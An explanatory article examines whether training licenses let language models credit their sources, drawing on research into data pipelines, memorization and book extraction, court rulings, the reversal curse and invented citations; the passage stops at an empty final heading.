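# Does Licensing Data for Training Let a Model Attribute It?

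## What training does to a licensed document

A training license is a contract in which a publisher or other owner of text permits an AI developer to train a language model on that text. A language model is a program that predicts text using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These numbers are all that a finished model keeps of what it was trained on. Many publishers who sign such contracts want credit as well as money, so they would like a chatbot to name the newspaper whose reporting it repeats. The license alone cannot make this happen because it changes nothing in the model. The calculation that adjusts the weights has no input for who owns a text or on what terms the developer obtained it.

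Licensing contracts distinguish two permissions. A training right lets a developer use content to adjust a model's weights. A display right lets a developer show summaries, quotes or links from content found through retrieval, which means searching for documents while the model is answering and adding them to its input. The 44 deals in Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* include both kinds. The academic publisher Wiley sold one-time access to older books for training, for $23 million, while the Washington Post's deal with OpenAI promises "summaries, quotes, and links to original reporting", and its announcement does not mention training. Retrieval can supply a page's title and address along with its text, so the system can link to the page. In Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing*, the licensing lawyer Aaron Rubin distinguishes the two kinds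 of deal by what appears in the output. A retrieval deal concerns whether the content appears there with a citation and a link, whereas under a training deal a model learns from the content without necessarily reflecting any particular piece of it.

### From web page to training text

Suppose a newspaper publishes a story of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the closing of a bridge. On the web, the story is an HTML file with a headline, a byline, a header with the newspaper's name, and a footer with a copyright notice and a link to the terms of use. The story enters a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text corpus. Much of that corpus usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages.

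Software called an extractor turns the HTML into plain text, and can remove much of what identifies the story. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extractors that builders of large open corpora use. Only 39% of the pages that passed the later filters did so under more than one of the three, so the choice of extractor can decide whether the bridge story reaches the model at all. If it does, it may arrive without identifying details. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that keeps the main content of each page, ignores headers and footers, and then deletes every web address from the text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the builders of C4, an older corpus from Google, dropped lines that contained terms-of-use statements or did not end in a punctuation mark. The punctuation rule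 would remove most headlines and bylines.

The Intercept, an American news site, sued OpenAI in 2024 over the removal of author names, titles and copyright notices from its articles. Its data scientist found 2,753 of the site's web addresses in a public recreation of C4. According to the complaint, as Judge Rakoff (2025) summarizes it in *Opinion and Order*, none of those articles carried a copyright notice or terms of use, and the vast majority lacked both author and title. The Intercept also alleges that OpenAI used two extractors, Dragnet and Newspaper, for its own training sets. Dragnet cannot capture authors and titles. Newspaper can, but The Intercept alleges that OpenAI chose not to capture them, to keep the results consistent with Dragnet's. The judge let one claim against OpenAI go forward, but at that stage a court accepts a plaintiff's allegations as true without testing them.

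Developers can keep such details. The pipeline in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, puts the title and author at the start of articles from some sites. Its builders also checked the 1,000 largest domains in their web collection by hand and kept the 537 whose open licenses covered all the text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), from a Dutch project, describes software that records whether it found a page's license in the head, body or footer. That record is metadata, though, and reaches a model only if someone writes it into the training text.

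Deduplication comes next, and it can separate a story from its licensor. Websites copy news stories, and corpus builders remove the copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a first pass that found 67% of 38.7 billion web documents to be exact duplicates. A second pass looked for near-copies, such as the same text on several sites with different headers or footers, and kept the one the crawler had fetched most recently. Penedo and colleagues kept one at random. If forty sites reprint the bridge story, the surviving copy may well come from a site with no licensing contract.

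### The update

A tokenizer cuts the cleaned text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The story is now a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $n$ around 1,000. At each position the model, with weights $\theta$, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly it did on the tokens that actually came next:

$$L(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})$$

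If the story reads "the city closed the bridge" and the model gave "bridge" a probability of 0.02, that word adds $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9, to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add about 0.7. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make this loss small on average over the whole corpus. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out this objective.

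To get there, the training program computes the gradient of the loss: one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the plain form of the rule, found for example in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026), each step subtracts the gradient times a small constant $\eta$, the learning rate. Written for a batch $B_t$ of texts that the program processes together:

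$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x \in B_t} L(x;\theta_t)$$

Large training runs use more elaborate versions of this rule, such as ones that spread each gradient's effect over later steps. In these versions too, the text affects the model only through its gradient.

Suppose a developer has two copies of the bridge story, one from a licensed feed and one scraped without permission, and they are identical after cleaning, so $x^{\text{licensed}} = x^{\text{scraped}}$, token for token. The loss depends only on the tokens and the current weights, so both copies produce the same loss, the same gradient and the same update. If one training run uses the licensed copy and another uses the scraped copy, with the same texts in the same order and the same random starting point, both runs end with the same weights. The two models then assign the same probabilities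 to every possible answer, including any answer about their sources.

A license can make a difference before training by changing which text goes in. A publisher's feed may include archives that crawlers can't reach, or list the byline in a separate field. But the developer still has to choose to put that byline in the training text, and it could do the same with scraped pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar method, which puts the web domain before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and omits it for the last 10%. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so putting a newspaper's name before a story mainly trains it to predict the story from the name. This doesn't directly train it to predict the name from the story, which it would have to do to cite the source.

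### Why the weights hold no list of documents

The FineWeb corpus of Penedo and colleagues holds 15 trillion tokens. A 1,000-token article is about 7 parts in 100 billion of that, and a publisher with a million such articles would supply less than a hundredth of one percent. The larger *Olmo 3* model, with 32 billion weights, trained on about 8 million tokens per update for a little under 700,000 updates. The bridge story would have made up one eight-thousandth of the tokens in one update, or in each of a handful of updates if the developers repeated it.

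What remains after the last update is the starting point plus a very long sum:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for batch $t$ (real runs vary $\eta$ along the way). The program keeps the total and discards the terms. Nobody can read the terms back off the total, and they are not independent of one another either, since each $g_t$ depends on the weights that all the earlier batches had produced. The same article would have pushed the weights somewhat differently a week sooner. Nor is there space for a catalogue on the side. The *Olmo 3* training mix contains 3.87 billion documents, which leaves the 32-billion-weight model with eight or nine weights per document, and it needs those same weights for grammar, arithmetic and everything else.

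OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* similarly says that, once training is complete, the model "does not retain access to data analyzed in training". This follows from the training procedure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* goes further, saying that the model does not retain copies of the sentences it processes. This is true in the sense that the model contains no file of sentences, but it is too strong in general, because models can memorize some passages well enough to reproduce them closely.

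Even with a perfect record of every update, a fact would often have no single source document. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of an earlier Olmo model and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a fictional government of Mars, into the training data. In two of their setups, the model was trained on each piece of knowledge ten times, 100 updates apart, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time. The probability of the correct words jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. Knowledge built up because each jump came before the previous one had worn off. Identical copies produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and by 2,000 updates the two methods had reached a similar level. In the paraphrase version, ten different texts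 had jointly produced the knowledge.

The number of texts can be much larger than ten. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with 2,048 invented facts mixed in at controlled rates, up to about 1,000 exposures per fact. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, the hundredth document to report a fact adds about a tenth of what the tenth one added, and removing any one of the hundred makes almost no difference. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports a compatible pattern in real corpora, with models answering questions much better when many pretraining documents support the fact. These are mostly small or old models, and larger ones probably need fewer repetitions (Chang and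 colleagues saw bigger jumps at 7 billion weights than at 1 billion). Crediting a single source makes most sense for an exclusive that only one newspaper carried, but a model is also least likely to have learned that kind of fact.

### Four things that "attribution" can mean

A publisher who asks for attribution may have any of four things in mind. For an answer about the bridge they would be:

- Internal citation: the model names the newspaper from its weights alone, without looking anything up.
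- Contributive attribution: someone identifies the training documents that caused the model to produce the answer.
- Corroborative attribution: someone finds a document that supports the answer, whether or not it had any part in causing it.
- Provenance: the developer keeps a record that the story went into the corpus, where it came from and on what terms.

The terms "contributive" and "corroborative" come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which treats both as instances of one scheme. A scoring rule $v$ assigns a number to each pair of a statement $z$ from an output and a possible source $s$, and $s$ counts as an attribution for $z$ if that number reaches a chosen threshold. The possible sources come from the collection being searched, which may or may not be the training corpus.

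Attribution depends on the choice of $v$. For corroboration, $v$ can test whether the source $s$ entails the statement $z$, regardless of the model. If a model outputs 3,475 kilometers as the diameter of the moon, any reliable astronomy page with that figure corroborates it, including one written after training ended. For contribution, $v$ has to be counterfactual, so it depends on the particular model and on how its output would have differed under different training data.

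Worledge and colleagues want to keep the documents that support a statement separate from those that caused a model to produce it, because neither kind can stand in for the other. A supporting page does little to explain why a model produced a statement or to help correct the model when the statement is wrong. Methods for finding causes sometimes flag training documents whose content has nothing to do with the output. Gaber and colleagues found a large gap between support and cause in experiments with English–Arabic models. In a model with 360 million weights, training on a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other only 0.9% as much, on average, as training on it in the language of the questions. In a 7-billion-weight model, the figure was 5.9%. An Arabic newspaper's report could therefore fully support an English answer and have contributed almost nothing to it.

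The same gap exists within one language. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an output's close resemblance to an existing text does not show that the model relied on that text. It adds a criterion that requires neither resemblance nor influence, which is to credit any work the developer used in training or deployment. If everyone cooperated, this would be the easiest kind of credit to provide, since it takes only an honest record of the corpus. But what developers publish can be far more general. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which state law requires, refers to datasets with trillions of tokens, including "data that may be protected by copyright".

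Of the four meanings, a training license contributes directly only to provenance, because the contract records where an archive came from and on what terms. The contract can show that the developer had permission to use the newspaper's archive, but finding out whether the bridge story survived extraction, filtering and deduplication requires the developer's own logs.

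## How much of its training text a model can reproduce

When a model has memorized a passage, the publisher has a better chance of recognizing its own text, because a long exact copy is easier to spot than a borrowed fact. If a chatbot produced fifty words of the bridge story in order, the newspaper would recognize them as its own. Researchers have found that this is rarely possible for most texts, but some models can reproduce nearly all of a few well-known books.

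### Testing for memorization

Testers usually take a passage from the training data, give the model the first part, called the prefix, and check whether it continues with the second part, the suffix. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model produces exactly $s$ when prompted with some $k$-token prefix $p$ that directly precedes $s$ in the training data. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Later papers call this discoverable extraction and commonly use 50 tokens each for the prefix and suffix. In Carlini and colleagues' data, 50 tokens came to about 25 words.

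A broader definition, extractable memorization, counts a text as memorized if any prompt makes the model produce it, even a prompt that isn't in the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) credits this definition to Milad Nasr and colleagues and objects that such definitions can overcount memorization. For example, a model told to repeat "cat" 1,000 times can output a long string that it never stored.

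The greedy test can also underestimate how much a model can reproduce. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. With greedy decoding, the model matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

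Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of the suffix directly. If a passage $z$ has a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens, this probability is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} P(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1})$$

A single run of the model over the passage gives every factor in the product. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts produces the suffix is then

$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

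For the Pythia passage, with $p_z = 0.162$, six attempts give a 65% chance of at least one exact copy and fourteen give 92%. Hayes and colleagues call a passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ attempts have at least a probability $p$ of reproducing it exactly at least once. The Pythia passage meets this definition with $n = 14$ and $p = 0.9$, although the greedy test would classify it as not extractable.

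A match is weak evidence of memorization if the suffix was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia text from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with similar text that the model had not trained on. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. The paper's refined definition counts a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable unseen text and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

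A failed test isn't conclusive either, because a model may have memorized a passage that that test doesn't bring out (*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026).

### What makes memorization more likely

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. The researchers built a test set with many repeated passages and varied three things.

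- **Model size.** Each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Duplication.** Models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data. The rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900.
- **Prompt length.** The 6-billion-weight model reproduced 33% of the suffixes after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix.

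To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-2, an older model with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of its correct completions were things like number sequences and common phrases. These percentages are high because the test set favored repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites estimates between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences across language models.

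Newer models also reproduce repeated text more often, though by very different amounts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested Comma, a model trained on the openly licensed Common Pile, with 1,000 passages and ten attempts at each. Comma produced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.9% of attempts when a passage occurred once in the training data, and in 48.5% when it occurred ten or more times. The second figure is rough because only 26 passages occurred that often. For Olmo 3, the corresponding rates were 0.2% and 2.8%. The two models are hard to compare directly because the "ten or more" groups may contain very different numbers of copies.

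If the bridge story was an exclusive that appeared in the training data only once, these rates suggest that a model would rarely continue it word for word, even when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens. An exact continuation is more likely if many sites reprinted the story and several copies survived deduplication.

### How much text the weights have room for

Measuring the total capacity of a model requires separating memorization from generalization, meaning what a model has learned about language or the world beyond any one text. A model that correctly completes "What is $2^{100}$?" may have stored that line or may have done the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues separate the two by asking how much shorter a text becomes when one compresses it with the help of the trained model. A probability model can encode a text $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so likely texts get short codes. They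 compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general knowledge of the data:

$$\text{mem}(x) \approx -\log_2 p_\theta(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_\theta(x),\, p_{\hat\theta}(x)\}$$

Suppose the reference model needs 2.5 bits per token for a 50-token passage, or 125 bits in all. If the trained model gives the passage a probability of 16.2%, as in the Pythia example, it needs only 2.6 bits for the whole passage, so it has memorized about 122 bits.

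To find the most a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict a particular one better than chance only by memorizing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. As they added sequences, the total a model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

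If the same number held for a model with 70 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the sum would be

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.017 \text{ bits per token}$$

The model's whole capacity is 252 billion bits, or about 31.5 gigabytes. The corpus is the size of 15 billion 1,000-token articles, so an even spread would give each article 17 bits, about enough for two letters of plain text. Models use their capacity unevenly, however. An exact copy of an article would take 2,500 bits at the assumed 2.5 bits per token, so the model would have room for about 100 million such articles, or around 0.7% of the corpus, if it stored nothing else.

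That is a long extrapolation, because a 70-billion-weight model is about 3,500 times larger than the largest models in the random-sequence experiment, which had about 20 million weights. Other setups also give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a different family of small models and finds only about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits, which comes from training models on invented facts. At these values, the 70-billion-weight model would hold about 7 or 17.5 gigabytes.

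The broad conclusion holds whichever estimate is right. Morris and colleagues show that the total information a model memorizes from independent texts can't exceed the information in its weights. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, which for the same model and corpus comes to 0.075 bits per token. Even at that limit, the model could store only about 3% of the corpus exactly, again assuming 2.5 bits per token.

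Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text from FineWeb, after removing every duplicate. With a large enough training set, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on. Generalization could then explain all the successful extractions. Commercial corpora are less thoroughly deduplicated, and some texts, including popular books, appear in them many times.

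### Whole books

A model can have a low average rate of reproduction and still have memorized a particular book completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, for memorization of individual books (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. They picked half at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

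They moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time. The first 50 tokens in each window were the prefix, and the last 50 were the suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, since a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reach only about 0.5%. A book's extraction coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted suffix.

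Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of Books3 passages on average, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. But coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and almost all of Orwell's *1984* was extractable. The table shows coverage at higher thresholds for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | $p_z \ge 1\%$ | $p_z \ge 10\%$ | $p_z \ge 50\%$ |
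|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so including a book in the corpus doesn't determine whether a model memorizes it. Size alone doesn't determine this either, since Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B. Within the Llama family, newer versions typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Memorization also varied between companies' models. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B but 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight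 model.

Longer prompts extracted more text from some books. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share of the text extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Other passages could not be extracted at any length tested. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words, with only chapter headings supplied along the way. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

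Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked their method on books that the models couldn't have memorized, including four published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. For one of these, the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every suffix outside the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability more than a trillion times smaller than the 0.1% threshold. Chance therefore can't explain the *Harry Potter* result. If anything, the measurements are too low, because they count only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to include copies with small changes using less computation.

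Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't see the token probabilities and the companies add safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in August and September 2025. The researchers counted only long stretches of output that matched a book almost word for word. Most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% of the text or less, but they recovered at least 94% of two of the books from one model. They had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results can't be used to estimate recovery for books in general, and they don't cover newer models. The results do show that models without public weights can also memorize whole books.

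### Do the weights contain copies?

Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions in November 2025 on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The Munich Regional Court, ruling on a claim by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, held that memorizing song lyrics in a model and outputting them are both acts of reproduction under copyright law, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). The court pointed to token probabilities for the lyrics that were "often close to 100%", as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Justice Joanna Smith wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright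 Works", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). Getty never argued that the model stored copies, so the London court did not have to weigh the kind of evidence that persuaded the Munich judges, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Getty instead argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. The Munich court later also ruled against Suno, a music generator, as Rath reported in July in *Klage der Gema* (2026). It compared what the model does to the compression in JPEG images and MP3 files, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

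### Reciting a text without naming it

Even a copy in the Munich court's sense need not include the name of its source. A model continues the bridge story by predicting its next words, and the newspaper's name helps with that only where the story mentions it. In the book experiments, the researchers knew which book a passage came from because they had taken the prefix from their own copy. Someone who sees the same passage in a chatbot's answer has no such copy to identify it by.

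A match with a known text can also suggest the wrong source. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it could complete four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very likely learned from other pages. The seven largest models in the study all reproduced the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that are common on the web. Someone who attributed a model's output of these passages to Coates's book, or to the copy of *Beloved* in the training data, could easily be crediting the wrong document.

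Duplication therefore both helps and hurts a publisher that wants credit. If forty sites reprint the bridge story and several copies reach the training data, a model is more likely to memorize it, but the model could have learned the words from any of those copies. Text that occurs only once has an obvious source, but models seldom memorize it.

Even a memorized credit line may be unreliable. The Llama models could reproduce text from the copyright notice of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a book published after they were trained, because many books carry nearly the same notice.

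A model probably learns mostly facts from a news story, rather than its wording. If the bridge could have closed on any of 4,096 dates, storing the right one takes 12 bits, while storing the 1,000-token article exactly would take about 2,500 bits under the earlier assumption. A model can therefore hold many more facts than passages, though far from every fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data.

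A model can also learn a fact from several articles without memorizing any of them, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases. It might then give the correct date for the bridge closure even if no extraction test recovered the newspaper's story. Its answer would contain no distinctive wording to trace, and if a reader asked where the date came from, the model might make up a reference.

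## Whether a model can name where it learned something

A language model without a search tool predicts the name of a source as it predicts any other text. A name becomes a likely answer only if it appeared near the relevant content in the training data, usually because other writers named the source. Thousands of pages quote Hamlet's soliloquy and name the play. Later papers that describe a famous study's findings also give its title and authors. The title of a Wikipedia article is usually its subject, so the same words recur throughout the text. The bridge story has none of these advantages. Its byline may have been lost during extraction, and people who mention the closure rarely say which newspaper reported it.

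A model may learn to give a correct citation from documents other than the one it cites. For example, it could learn from later papers that a team discovered an effect, without training on that team's own paper. A license for that paper would then have played no part in the model's ability to credit the team.

Studies of academic references show that models cite well-known work more reliably than obscure work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. The real papers they named were heavily cited, with medians between 359 and 1,133 citations depending on the model. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders.

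*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern across 13 models and 40 areas of computer science. When the researchers repeated a request, the models kept citing famous papers such as "U-Net". The share of references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, partly because the models' training data ended before many of the latest papers appeared.

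### From the source to the fact, and back

Suppose a page does name the newspaper: "The Chronicle reports that the Mill Street bridge closed on May 4." Write $s$ for the newspaper's name and $f$ for the fact that follows it. As with a web domain placed before a document, training on this sentence mainly improves $p_\theta(f \mid s)$, the probability of the fact given the name, while crediting the newspaper requires $p_\theta(s \mid f)$. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

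$$p(s \mid f) = \frac{p(s)\,p(f \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,p(f \mid s')}$$

Someone with access to the model's probabilities could in principle compute this sum for a list of newspapers. A chatbot instead predicts the name directly from the question. The formula would also be little help with a widely reported fact. If the model has learned the date from many pages, it gives May 4 a high probability after any newspaper's name. The terms $p(f \mid s')$ are then nearly equal, and the result is close to $p(s)$, which is highest for whichever newspaper the training text mentions most.

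In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that learn a fact in one direction also learn it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about invented people, with 30 wordings of each fact. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. Given a description and asked for the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training and 0.0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, other model families and more paraphrases didn't help.

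The same effect seems to appear in ordinary pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because Berglund and colleagues couldn't see GPT-4's training data. They also found that a model can easily use a statement in either direction when it is in the prompt.

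Later work showed that the effect depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got large improvements by also training on reversed text. They say the problem persists even with huge corpora because most facts are rare, and many may appear in only one order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with ordinary next-token models by changing only the training data.

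According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), these fixes enabled reversal only when training made the model predict the entity it would later have to name. The model seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. A newspaper's name should therefore sometimes come after the story in the training text. A byline at the top comes too early. A copyright line in the footer is better placed, but extractors often remove footers.

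Even these fixes wouldn't settle whom to credit for a fact that many newspapers reported. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid question.

### How often models invent references

Researchers have mostly studied invented references in academic writing, where databases make it fairly easy to check whether a paper exists. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models to write about 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial errors. In a 2024 study of references for medical reviews, Chelli and colleagues found that the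 share of invented references ranged from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard.

Newer models do better, but they still invent many references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were invented references and 14.9% were correct in every detail. For the five models released in 2026, the figures were 35.3% and 31.8%. The task was unusual because 50 of the removed references were themselves fabrications in published papers, so those passages had no real original to recover, although another real paper might have fit. Adjusting for the mix of passages made little difference.

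The table shows three of the stronger models. A paper counts as "real" if its title matched an existing paper and at least one identifier led to that paper.

| Model | Real paper | Authors correct, among real papers | Every detail correct, among all responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

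When models named a real paper, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but a correct author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, they typically got the first author right and invented the rest. One would expect this if the models had learned about papers from other people's citations, which often shorten the list to "Smith et al."

Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 more freedom by asking it for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, again without search. They matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model used little reasoning and 84.8% when it used more. Some of the unmatched references may also be real, because the matching process could have missed them. With little reasoning, the average match rate by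 field ranged from 53.3% to 85.6%.

GPT-5.5 therefore names a real paper most of the time, but neither study checked whether the paper supported the text or could show that the model had learned anything from that paper. Rates would probably be worse for news. Academic papers cite one another in a standard format, so a model has many chances to learn a title together with its authors, but few news stories are cited this way.

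*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a lower rate, with 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) invented. But it tested the consumer version of ChatGPT, so web search may have helped. Models invent far fewer references when the prompt includes a list of real papers to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched no paper on the list. Most research has studied attribution to outside sources like these. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 126 such studies and only 25 of attribution from a model's own weights. However, search doesn't eliminate invented references, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also found.

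### Why a model guesses

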